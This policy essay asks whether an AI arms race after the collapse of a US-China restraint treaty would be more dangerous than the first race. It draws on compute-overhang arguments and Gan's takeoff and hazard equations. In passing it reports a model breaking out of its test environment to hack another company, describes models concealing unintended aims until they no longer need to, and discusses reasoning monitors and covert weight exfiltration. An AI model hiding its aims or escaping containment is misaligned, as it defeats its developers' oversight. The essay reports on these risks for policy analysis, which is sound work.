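# Safety shortcuts in crash AI programs after a restraint agreement collapses

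## What a reconstitution race is and which safety work it could cut

A reconstitution race is a competition between states to rebuild their frontier AI programs after an agreement restraining them collapses. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the states are mainly the United States and China, where companies develop most of these models. No such agreement is in force, so no such race has happened yet. The possibility matters because there are now detailed proposals for a halt or slowdown, and a government considering one has to ask what would happen if the other side withdrew in, say, the fifth year.

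The fear is that each side would launch a crash program, with top priority, ample money and the goal of finishing as soon as possible. People who run such programs may drop tests, research and protective measures they would keep if they had more time. If they did, and the result were more dangerous than the competition the agreement had stopped (the "first race"), a fragile agreement could be worse than none. Supporters of a pause would then have to show either that it would hold or that the world could survive its collapse.

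Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who drafted one restraint plan put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. *Introducing Plan A*, published in Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the same plan, cites arms control as a precedent. The START treaties on nuclear arsenals lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

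### Two proposals

The stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safe before they build it. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). That is a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A cap on computation alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms have cut the computation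 needed for a given capability about threefold each year. The parties would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and the halt could last decades.

Plan A is looser. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario called *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments forbid an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates out of control, but they allow ordinary progress. Existing companies keep training models in data centers that the rival country can audit, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of top human experts and set those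 models to work on making more powerful ones safe. Developers publish their research methods, and a consortium decides which of the published algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) raises concerns about this arrangement.

The two plans would leave a state with very different assets on the day of a collapse.

| | Treaty draft (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
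|---|---|---|
| Chips | The existing stock and monitored new production, all in declared sites apart from small clusters | A much larger stock, unless the parties carry out the plan's rule to destroy compute added since the deal |
| Stored models | Models from before the treaty, with little further training, and small new ones | New models up to the current ceiling |
| Staff | Frontier researchers in permitted work, with inspectors tracking their employment | Teams still at work in the same companies |
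| Methods | Mostly what the field knew at signing | Everything published since, including techniques that nobody may use |

Under the treaty draft, a state that quit would have to rebuild its AI program, but it would start from a strong base. Scher and colleagues considered having the parties scrap their chips and the factories that make them, in which case a violator might need a decade or more to build new infrastructure. They decided against it so that existing models could keep doing useful work, and they accept that this allows a faster breakout. They also count between 50 and 100 models already trained above the cap by mid-2025, many of them openly released and impossible to recall. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, who would still be working somewhere, though out of practice.

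Plan A would leave much less to rebuild. A party could quit the agreement by training past the ceiling with the data centers and teams it already had, including its safety staff. After a long halt under a stricter agreement, a company would have to reassemble its testers and security engineers along with everyone else, and a manager in a hurry could hire the model-builders first.

### How an agreement ends

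An agreement can end without a race if the parties decide that the danger has passed and lift the limits together. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for this, including years of demonstrated success in alignment and a consensus that its methods work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls such a trigger a relaxation condition and envisions raising the permitted training compute gradually. No party has left the agreement in this case, and each knows that its rival's limit rises with its own. Companies would compete again, perhaps hard, but no state would be rebuilding its AI program out of fear that a rival had already started.

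In a lawful withdrawal, by contrast, a state announces that it will leave, waits out a notice period (four months, in Finke's recommendation) and is then free to train what it likes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons lets a member withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events that led it to do so. In Finke's hypothetical equivalent for AI, a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train at the permitted limit and begins to build the facilities. A signatory that expects to lose its lead has a reason to leave. States may dispute whether a withdrawal is lawful, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a step that the United Nations does not recognize as legitimate. The legal point may matter little to the remaining parties, because they know when their rival's restraint ends and have strong reason to start preparing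 before then.

The third ending begins with a breakout, in which one party advances beyond the agreed limits, secretly or openly. A rival finds out and restarts its own program, with no notice period and possibly without knowing how far behind it is. How fast the violator advances, and how easily others detect it, depends on which chips it uses. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A state that seized its own declared data centers would move far faster, but everyone would probably notice. Suspicion alone could also lead a rival to restart. Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips unless inspectors can show otherwise, and they foresee leaders weighing the risk of a rival's covert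 project against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Withdrawal and breakout produce reconstitution races, and the expiry of a fixed-term treaty can too. Finke points out that developers who are confident that the parties will not renew the treaty could spend its final period preparing to speed up. That would resemble a withdrawal with years of notice.

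### The safety work at stake

Evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous capabilities and behavior, before and during its use. For example, before any customer gets access, a developer can give a newly trained model a series of hacking tasks in a sealed environment and see which ones it completes. Developers can't infer the results from the training budget. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, and propose limits on computation only because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer that skips the hacking tests may therefore release a capability it doesn't know about, and learn of it only after people have been harmed. Running the tests doesn't guarantee that the developer will find the capability, either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe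 the science of evaluations as still in its early stages.

Alignment work is research and training meant to make a model pursue what its developers intend. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart a training run with a different architecture. Restarting is expensive, and developers may be tempted to skip it because a model with unintended aims can look well behaved. Kokotajlo worries that a capable model that understands its own situation could conceal such aims until it no longer needed to. The developer would then have built on a flaw that ordinary testing and correction would not have exposed.

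Security covers protecting models, code and facilities from theft and sabotage, and containing the models themselves. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, operators would restrict a data center's network connections so tightly that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people at the door for USB drives. Without such limits, a rival's agents could steal the model and run it without the safeguards its makers had put around it. The model could also escape on its own. 80,000 Hours recounts an incident at OpenAI in which a model exploited previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face. Containment therefore has to cover testing as well as the finished product.

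Haste would probably threaten some of this work more than the rest. A developer can add guards and network limits during a training run, so they mainly add expense and inconvenience. Testing a finished model or repeating a failed run directly delays completion. Measures that seem to require only more computing power can also cause delays. Kokotajlo notes that if alignment takes extra compute, the training run may have to last longer. Even with an unlimited budget, a government could avoid only some of these tradeoffs.

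### What counts as a safety shortcut

An accident in a hurried program does not prove that the hurry caused it. An omission counts as a safety shortcut only if it passes three tests:

1. The people in charge knew of the step and could have taken it.
2. They dropped, shortened or postponed it.
3. They did so because of time pressure.

For example, many current models work through a problem in readable text before they answer, and a human or another model can check that text for signs of trouble. Astral Codex Ten suggests that under Plan A developers would have no competitive reason to rush toward designs whose reasoning nobody can read. A company in a race takes a shortcut if it gives up this monitoring because an unreadable design will reach the goal sooner. If it gives up the monitoring because its researchers find that the text does not reflect what the model is really doing, it has made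 a technical judgment, perhaps a wrong one, and the case fails the third test. If the company keeps the monitoring but the model has hidden its aims from every method then in existence, the accident comes from ignorance and fails the first test. More time might have produced better methods, so haste can still have contributed to the harm, even though the company skipped no safety step available to it.

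When an agreement ends, some checks also disappear without any developer choosing to drop them. The treaty draft would let inspectors refuse a training run and let the coalition's technical body pause one that showed worrying behavior, but those powers would lapse with the treaty. Losing them may well raise the risk, but it counts as a shortcut only if the developer could have kept a comparable check of its own and dropped it to save time.

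Time pressure is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because cost, secrecy, habit and disagreement about the value of a test can all lead to the same omission. The best evidence is a record from the time that gives speed as the reason. Without such a record, it helps to know whether the same organization took the omitted step when it was under less pressure.

### Two claims that can come apart

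Arguments about a failed pause often conflate the claim that the rebuild would cut safety work with the claim that it would be more dangerous than the first race, though neither implies the other.

Suppose that before the agreement the company spent ten weeks testing each new model. After the collapse it still spends ten weeks, but it now has ten times the compute. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion run about five times as fast. During ten weeks of testing, the frontier could then move as far as it would once have moved in fifty, so the tests would go out of date much sooner even though the company hadn't cut any of them.

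Suppose instead that compute is unchanged but researchers used the pause to develop better safety tests. Over the full ten weeks, the new tests catch far more problems than the old ones did, and even a five-week version catches more than the old ones caught in ten. If the company runs the five-week version because it is in a hurry, that meets all three tests for a shortcut, yet its models may be safer at release than those from the first race.

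Forethought's objection to Plan A rests on the first kind of case. Forethought predicts that accumulated chips and unused software techniques alone would make the race faster and more dangerous, without assuming that developers skip tests. Evidence that rushed programs usually keep their safety procedures would therefore not answer the objection. Proof that rushed programs cut corners would not settle whether a pause had been a mistake either, since companies in the first race may cut corners too.

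The two claims also need different evidence. Past crash programs, beginning with the Manhattan Project, left records of which known precautions people skipped and why. Historical records cannot establish how a second AI race would compare with the first, because that also depends on how fast the second would run, how many competitors would join it and how much safety knowledge they would bring.

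## The case that the second race would be more dangerous than the first

People who expect a reconstitution race to be worse than the first race usually point to the conditions the agreement would leave behind. Rivals would restart with far more compute than before. More projects would be near the frontier, with smaller gaps and little trust between them. Some of their best people would have left the field, and the first new models might be far more capable than any that had been tested. Forethought gives the fullest recent version of the argument, though it covers only some of these points and remains sympathetic to Plan A, the proposal it criticizes.

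### More compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to write Plan A, says in his 80,000 Hours interview that if the deal broke down, the racers would have perhaps ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had, and everything would go faster. Plan A's rule to destroy compute added since the deal is meant to prevent this. Forethought works out what happens if nobody carries out the rule. In Plan A's scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, the explosion would run 25 times as fast after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times as fast after one in 2040. What would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and perhaps a day in the second.

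Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides an equation for checking such figures. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the growth of capability as

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

F is capability, on a scale that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff, where a model can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1 at the end, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. K is all the compute a developer has, and x is the share it spends on making models more capable, which is half at full speed. φ(F) is the productivity of research with a model of capability F. Gan sets it so that, for the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, so the pace at any given capability doubles every twelve months. Without a pause, the takeoff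 lasts 18 months.

To see what a pause does, think of the takeoff as a fixed amount of research, which takes less time when the pace is higher. Over 18 months, with the pace doubling every year, that amount is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. After a pause of d months the pace at the restart is already 2^(d/12) times higher, so the new takeoff lasts T months, where

2^(d/12) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

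For a 24-month pause, the first factor is 4, the bracket must equal 0.457, and T is 6.5 months. For a five-year pause, the factor is 32 and T is just under one month. The restart times below are calculated from Gan's assumptions, and those for 12 and 24 months match Gan's published values.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Pace at restart | Length of takeoff | Time in the upper half of the capability scale |
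|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 4× | 2× | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 4× | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 months | 64× | 8× | 3.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 60 months | 1,024× | 32× | 1.0 month | 0.2 months |

At four times the pace, an 18-month takeoff would still take more than four and a half months, because a shorter takeoff gains less from compute added while it runs. The last column probably matters most for safety. Gan places three quarters of the catastrophe risk of an unpaused takeoff in the upper half of the scale. Developers who never paused would have about three months in that half to notice trouble and react, compared with six weeks after a two-year pause and about one week after a five-year pause.

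By the same equation, takeoff would last about 8 months with Kokotajlo's tenfold increase in compute and about 3 months with his hundredfold increase. Forethought uses a steeper estimate, which would cut 18 months to between 3 and 4 months with the tenfold increase and to about 3 weeks with the hundredfold increase. The second race would be much faster than the first under either estimate, but whether people would still have time to react depends on which one is right.

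The five-year figure needs the most caution. Gan takes the growth of compute as given and acknowledges that a pause could change how much companies invest. Plan A's scenario, as Forethought reports it, has compute growing about fivefold a year until 2033 and then by only 25% to 100% a year. A five-year pause beginning in 2035 would then add roughly tenfold rather than a thousandfold, and the takeoff after it would last about 8 months if compute immediately returned to its old growth rate. If inspectors kept the stock of chips constant, or if the parties destroyed what they had added, compute would not make the second race any faster.

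The 18-month figure for an unpaused takeoff is also uncertain. Gan takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and cites forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months but slow cases (90th percentiles) of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If an unpaused takeoff lasted 36 months, the same arithmetic gives about 17.5 months after a two-year pause and 3.4 months after a five-year one. The second race would still be faster than the first, but after a two-year pause it would last about as long as the unpaused takeoff in Gan's example.

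One reader of Forethought's essay also pointed out that if an experiment takes a week to show a result, more compute won't shorten the wait. If a takeoff needs ten such experiments, each depending on the one before, it will last at least ten weeks. That would hardly affect the 6.5 months after a two-year pause, but it would rule out the single month after a five-year pause, and it makes Forethought's single day look implausible. Developers might find ways around some of the slow steps, but to go that fast they would need to get around nearly all of them at once.

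A faster takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous, since safety knowledge also builds up during a pause in Gan's model. Forethought adds that the harm depends on how dangerous the first race would have been. People who are fairly optimistic about the first race therefore have the most reason to worry about the second. If an intelligence explosion was 99 percent likely to end in human extinction, a faster one could add little risk. But if compute shortages would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, a pause that let chips pile up could create a new danger.

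### What happened after pauses in other technologies

The argument from compute assumes that if development of a technology pauses while its main input keeps improving, progress is unusually fast once development resumes. The unused potential is usually called an overhang. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which steady growth was paused by an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then returned rapidly toward the old trend because inputs had improved. He found none in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 cost and production series, several hundred graphs in all.

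The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other uses, and didn't properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and a jet-powered car set the record for the first time that year. Two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record still fell slightly short of the old trend before progress stalled again.

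Optical cables showed the expected curve more clearly, but for a different reason. Progress was held up because engineers could not build the fourth generation of cable until they had three changes working together. Particle accelerators advanced in similar bursts as new designs replaced exhausted ones. No outside authority had stopped either technology, so neither is a precedent for a ban.

Heninger also considered technologies that governments or scientists had restricted. He could find no usable price data for alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that thirteen years of industrial progress had suddenly made drink much cheaper. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. The rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. Advocates of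 nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, to their 1960s level. They don't expect the millionfold fall that would occur if the 1960s trend had continued in the background.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled people move elsewhere. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so they improve more slowly. He concludes that AI development would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace.

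Heninger's survey is good evidence that a jump is not certain, but it contains few close parallels. Of its hundreds of graphs, only a handful show a pause imposed from outside, and only those can test the claim. None of them shows two rival powers abandoning a ban and restarting at top priority. A government in that position would drop the ban entirely and not wait for private investors to recover their enthusiasm. The land speed record attracted little money even at its height, and Heninger suggests that someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

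Whether chips would keep improving depends on the agreement. AI is a major market for the processors it uses, so a strict halt would probably slow their development, as Heninger expects. Under Plan A, however, companies keep buying huge numbers of chips to serve customers. A reader of AI Impacts also suggested that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute. If so, more and cheaper chips would advance AI more directly than better engines advanced cars. AI could also speed up research on itself, unlike cars or cables. These differences make Heninger's cases a weak guide to a ban that collapses into a race, though the cases are still a reasonable guide to one that governments relax in peacetime.

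### Closer rivals, and more of them

An agreement can narrow the gap between competitors even if everyone complies with it. Plan A would do this through open publication and by spreading large data centers to more countries. Forethought reports that the United States has about 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent, and that by 2040 these shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent. The American advantage over China shrinks from 10:1 to less than 2:1, and many more companies and countries could attempt an intelligence explosion.

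A narrower gap matters because a careful developer needs a lead to be able to stop and fix a serious flaw. For example, it might want to halt and retrain its leading model if tests show that the model is hiding its aims. Gan calculates how long a leader can stop before a follower catches up. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader's ideas and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After both sides have paused for two years, the gap in capability is unchanged, but the follower has more compute and needs only 5.7 months. If the follower also has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research, it needs 4.4 months at the start of the pause and 1.2 months, or about five weeks, after two years.

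Having more projects adds risk even if each is as careful as before. If every project had an independent one-in-ten chance of losing control of its model, two projects would carry a 19 percent risk of at least one failure, and five projects a 41 percent risk. In practice the risks would not be independent, because projects using the same published methods might share the same flaw and so tend to fail together or not at all.

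This part of the case is weaker for other kinds of agreement. The treaty draft, for example, would ban research into better training methods, so the parties would have far less to learn from each other. Kokotajlo wants advanced AI to spread because he fears that one company or president could otherwise control all of it. Having many competitors may reduce that danger but make it harder for them to slow down together. Formal models of races give mixed results on whether close rivals cut safety.

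### Lost trust and renewed secrecy

When an agreement ends in a breakout, each party has to guess what else the other has hidden. Forethought thinks the fear of hidden work could start the race even without a violation. If a single project could reach superintelligence within a week and overpower everyone else, a government that merely suspected a rival of trying would be tempted to go first, and it would have little time to find out whether it was right. In the first race, a government could wait for better information, since being a few weeks late would probably not be fatal.

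Forethought also describes how a violator might undermine the inspection systems, start an intelligence explosion in secret, keep copying the model weights and new techniques out of its data centers, and prepare to defend those data centers for as long as possible. A secret program could hardly invite outside experts to test its models. It would also have to keep moving its most dangerous model, which would make that model harder to contain.

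Incomplete agreements have another weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, observes that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to comply. It quotes Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause and predicted that illegal laboratories would give safety less weight than legal ones. She also predicted that the least cautious researchers would work, perhaps remotely, for laboratories in countries outside the agreement. If Belrose is right, the people with the most recent experience when the agreement collapsed would be those who had taken the least care.

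Much of this also applies to the first race, though. Companies already keep their methods secret from one another, and Kokotajlo complains that they do so both for competitive reasons and to protect their image. Secrecy makes the second race more dangerous only to the extent that it exceeds the secrecy of the first. It very likely would if the agreement collapsed in a cheating scandal. If a party instead withdrew lawfully with a notice period, the parties might keep some communication channels open, and each would know roughly what the other had when the inspectors left.

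### Teams out of practice

Skilled work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. An experienced tester may recognize that a strange result comes from a broken test, or that an apparently harmless one deserves another week of investigation. If the testers spend ten years in other jobs and train no successors, much of this skill may disappear even if their reports survive.

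Investors could come back quickly once a ban ended, but companies would need longer to rebuild their staff. AI Impacts expects that a ban lasting more than a few years would discourage students from entering the field and lead some of those already in it to change careers. A crash program might therefore have ample funds and enormous data centers well before it had enough people who knew how to run them safely.

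This loss would make the second race more dangerous only if safety skills recover more slowly than the skills needed to build models, because it would also slow the race down. There are reasons to expect that safety skills would recover more slowly. Gan's takeoff begins with a model that can already automate machine-learning engineering. A state that had stored such a model would keep much of its engineering ability even if its engineers had retired. But the state would need experienced people before it could trust that model to check its successors.

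The problem would be serious after a long, strict halt and would hardly arise under Plan A, which keeps teams at work. But compute grows most and methods spread furthest under Plan A, while a strict halt could limit both. The strongest version of the case therefore can't be a simple sum of its points, because no single agreement would produce all of them at full strength.

### A jump that tests cannot follow

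Belrose predicted in 2023 that a pause would cause several harms, including a sudden jump in capability when it ended. As countries outside the agreement caught up, political pressure to lift the restrictions would grow, making a gradual, well-planned restart hard. Belrose was thinking of a pause that only some countries observed. The pressure would probably be stronger if China and the United States had both agreed to stop and one then caught the other cheating.

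An abrupt restart could be dangerous, according to Astral Codex Ten, because the next model may be far more powerful than anything researchers have studied. Hardware keeps improving during a pause, and when the pause ends, companies rush to use all of the improvement at once. Gradual progress, by contrast, lets developers find and correct faults in fairly simple systems before they build more powerful ones.

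Suppose compute has grown sixteenfold during a two-year pause. Without the pause, developers might first have trained models with two, four and eight times the original compute, learning something from each about how the next might fail. After the pause, they can go straight to sixteen times, with tests designed for a model from two years before. Under Plan A, the consortium would also have banned some techniques, and Forethought warns that a violator could adopt all of them almost instantly. Gan's equation doesn't include the jump from adopting banned techniques, so its restart times may be too long for a developer with those techniques ready to use.

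Tests can also fall behind because they take time. Without a pause, a takeoff spends three months in the upper half of Gan's capability scale, which is long enough for ten weeks of testing. After a two-year pause, it spends only about six weeks there, so a rival could complete the takeoff while a developer was still running the full ten weeks of tests on one model.

Developers could still partly control the size of the jump. They could train the intermediate models anyway, test each one and go on only when they understood the results. With sixteen times the compute, the smaller models would be quick to train, although testing would still take weeks. Skipping these stages because a rival is close behind would be a safety shortcut. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried about a pause with no planned end. He thought it would either need increasingly harsh international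 pressure to survive or collapse and release the accumulated compute all at once. If it collapsed, no one would have prepared a schedule for working through the intermediate models.

### Which premises concern speed

Accumulated compute and banned techniques would speed up development, leaving less time to act on test results even if developers skipped no safety work. The jump in capability is also mainly a matter of speed, except where developers could have built intermediate models and decided not to. Close rivals and lost trust make developers more likely to choose to cut safety, because a developer that stops has more to lose and less reason to believe that others will stop too. The loss of skilled people is a separate problem from both speed and the choice to cut safety. A team that no longer knows how to run a good test hasn't chosen to skip it, and more time would help only if the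 team used it to learn.

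## The case that years of restraint would leave developers better prepared

A collapse would end the inspections and revive the rivalry, but researchers would keep what they had learned while the agreement held. Developers could restart with better tests, better training methods and data centers built to resist theft, some of which did not exist during the first race. People who take this view can accept that the second race would be much faster. They argue that it would start from a safer position, so a few more years of safety research would be worthwhile even if the agreement then failed.

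Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argued in a March 2026 essay for "capability restraint", his term for slowing or stopping AI development. He says people need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of models won't destroy humanity. Handing much of the alignment work to AI systems would help, because human researchers are few and slow, but those systems would need time too. He says that people who oppose restraint while admitting that humanity might need a slowdown to survive are in effect planning to die if it does.

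Delay also has a drawback, since safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths and other disasters. Carlsmith puts an individual's ordinary risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for at least a few years, while the easiest discoveries remained. He doubts that governments could police research on better algorithms for decades, but he expects even temporary restraint to make a significant difference. He assumes that the parties end the restraint in an orderly way, so his estimate doesn't include the harm from a collapse.

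*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan is meant to advance work on aligning and controlling AI as well as to buy time. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan's open publication of methods should speed up safety science and expose dangerous practices and hidden biases. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says both countries could take the time to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is not against growth, but that people who want AI's benefits have to avoid its risks.

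Some of the preparation would be physical. A company that has run a data center with hardly any outside connections for three years can keep doing so after the inspectors leave. Its managers would have to decide to remove a working precaution, whereas in the first race they might never have built it. This helps less if the crash program rushes to build new data centers, though the designs and the people who know how to run them would still be available.

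### How safety knowledge enters the calculation

Gan's takeoff model, in which the takeoff after a two-year pause lasts 6.5 months instead of 18, also has an equation for danger:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

λ is the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, given that none has happened yet. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. It accrues every month, even if nobody is training a better model.

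The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In it, k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is how fast capability grows. During a pause dF/dt is zero, so only the danger from existing models remains.

S is safety knowledge. Because e^(−S) multiplies both terms, each additional unit of knowledge cuts the danger at every capability level to 37 percent of what it was. Knowledge grows according to

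dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

where time is in months and s is the share of compute spent on safety. At the usual 5 percent, the bracket equals 1 and a year of research adds 1.03 units, which cuts the hazard to 36 percent. Two years cut it to about 13 percent. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so a fourfold increase in the safety share speeds up learning by only half. If a developer pauses and moves all its capability research compute into safety, s rises to 55 percent and knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast. Two years of that would cut the hazard to about 1 percent of its former level.

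The hazard summed over the whole takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For a single developer that never pauses, H is 1.39, the probability is 75 percent, and each term contributes half of the hazard.

The 75 percent is a judgment that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The group also estimated that the probability would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan set the rate of learning at 0.086 so that a 12-month pause with no growth in compute would have the same effect. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research helps a great deal, and the group whose estimate supports that assumption favors a slowdown.

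### What a mutual pause achieves in the model

Gan also applies the danger equation to a leader and its follower together. If both race at full speed, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If both first pause and continue their safety research, it falls to 27 percent with a 12-month pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36 months. Both countries return to full speed after the pause, so the simulation is fairly close to a collapse in which both restart on the same day. The main difference is that in the simulation each side applies everything it has learned.

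These figures also assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the other country also completes its takeoff, the risk is 79 percent after the two-year pause and 99 percent without it. In the model, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and it still has to pass through the most dangerous levels of capability. The pause lowers the risk in both cases, but the large reduction depends on the danger ending with the first takeoff.

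An agreement could narrow the gap in safety knowledge by requiring both countries to do the same safety research. Gan finds that this would cut the risk remaining after a two-year pause by 39 percent if the danger ends once one country finishes its takeoff. For the case where both countries finish their takeoffs, the published comparison covers a 12-month pause by the leader alone. The risk then falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower learns as fast as the leader normally does.

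The benefit of a pause also depends on how long takeoff would last without one. If it would last 36 months, a two-year pause leaves a 26 percent risk instead of 7 percent, compared with 87 percent for an immediate race. Developers in a slow takeoff would have learned more along the way even without a pause, so the same two years add less.

### How much knowledge a crash program could ignore

Developers in a crash program might not use everything they knew. Gan doesn't calculate how much a developer could ignore before the second race became worse than the first, but Gan's equations allow a rough estimate for a single developer. The figures below are calculated from those equations and Gan's inputs, and Gan did not publish them.

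Suppose the developer pauses for two years at the start of the takeoff, keeps spending 5 percent of its compute on safety, and then restarts at full speed. If it forgot everything it had learned during the pause, it would accumulate a hazard of 2.45 after the restart (a 91 percent risk), compared with 1.39 in the first race (75 percent). The takeoff after the restart would be much shorter, so the developer would have far less time to learn. It would also spend fewer months with each dangerous model, but that would offset only part of the lost learning.

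If the developer applies the knowledge gained over the two years, the hazard falls from 2.45 to 0.31, and the risk after the restart is 27 percent. Keeping the existing model in use during the pause adds 0.02 to the hazard, which brings the total risk to 28 percent.

The break-even point is the share a of the pause's knowledge at which the total hazard equals that of the first race:

2.45 × e^(−2.07a) + 0.02 = 1.39

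The solution is about 0.28, so the developer would have to apply a little under seven months of the two years of research. This assumes the developer uses everything it learns after the restart. A team in a hurry might ignore new findings as readily as old ones, and if it ignores the same share of both, it breaks even at about 42 percent.

| Share of knowledge applied | Risk if the developer ignores only knowledge from the pause | Risk if it ignores the same share of all safety knowledge | As in the previous column, but research compute went to safety during the pause |
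|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 28% | 4% |
| 75% | 42% | 46% | 10% |
| 50% | 59% | 68% | 29% |
| 25% | 77% | 88% | 69% |
| 0% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Break-even share | 28% | 42% | 22% |

A crash program could therefore ignore more than half of its safety knowledge and still be no more dangerous than the first race. The comparison also favors the first race, because it assumes that developers who never paused would use everything they knew. If they also ignored 58 percent of it, the risk in the first race would be about 95 percent.

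The break-even shares don't depend on the 75 percent figure. If the first race carried a 25 percent risk and safety research worked equally well, every hazard would shrink in proportion. The risk after a two-year pause would be about 7 percent with full use of the knowledge.

These results depend on how the equation treats speed. It counts a given gain in capability as equally dangerous whether the gain takes a month or a day, except that a faster developer has less time to learn. People who fear the second race think speed is dangerous in itself, because nobody can react in time. In the upper half of Gan's capability scale, the takeoff after a two-year pause runs a little more than twice as fast as the first one did at the same level. If that doubled the danger of each gain in capability, the total risk would be 42 percent even with all the knowledge from the pause applied. The developer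 would still be better off than without a pause, but only if it applied more than 54 percent of that knowledge, up from 28 percent.

### Whether lessons from capped models carry over

The calculation assumes that a month of research is as useful during the pause as during the race. In the 2023 debate about a pause, Nora Belrose argued that research during a pause would be much less useful. Belrose sees feedback as the core of alignment work. Researchers observe how a model behaves, choose a correction and check whether it worked. A pause would restrict them to models under the cap, which at the time meant GPT-4 or weaker. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so further experiments on it might teach them little about the failures of stronger models.

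Belrose compared a long halt with the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no broadly capable language model to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and in Belrose's view the results did little good and sometimes misled the field. Such a halt could recreate those conditions, and researchers could come to accept plausible mistakes because no experiment could refute them.

One reply is that the case against a pause also assumes that some lessons from harmless models carry over to dangerous ones. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* notes that people who prefer gradual progress make this assumption. If it's true, research on capped models has lasting value. If it's false, developers would have reached their first dangerous model unprepared even without a pause.

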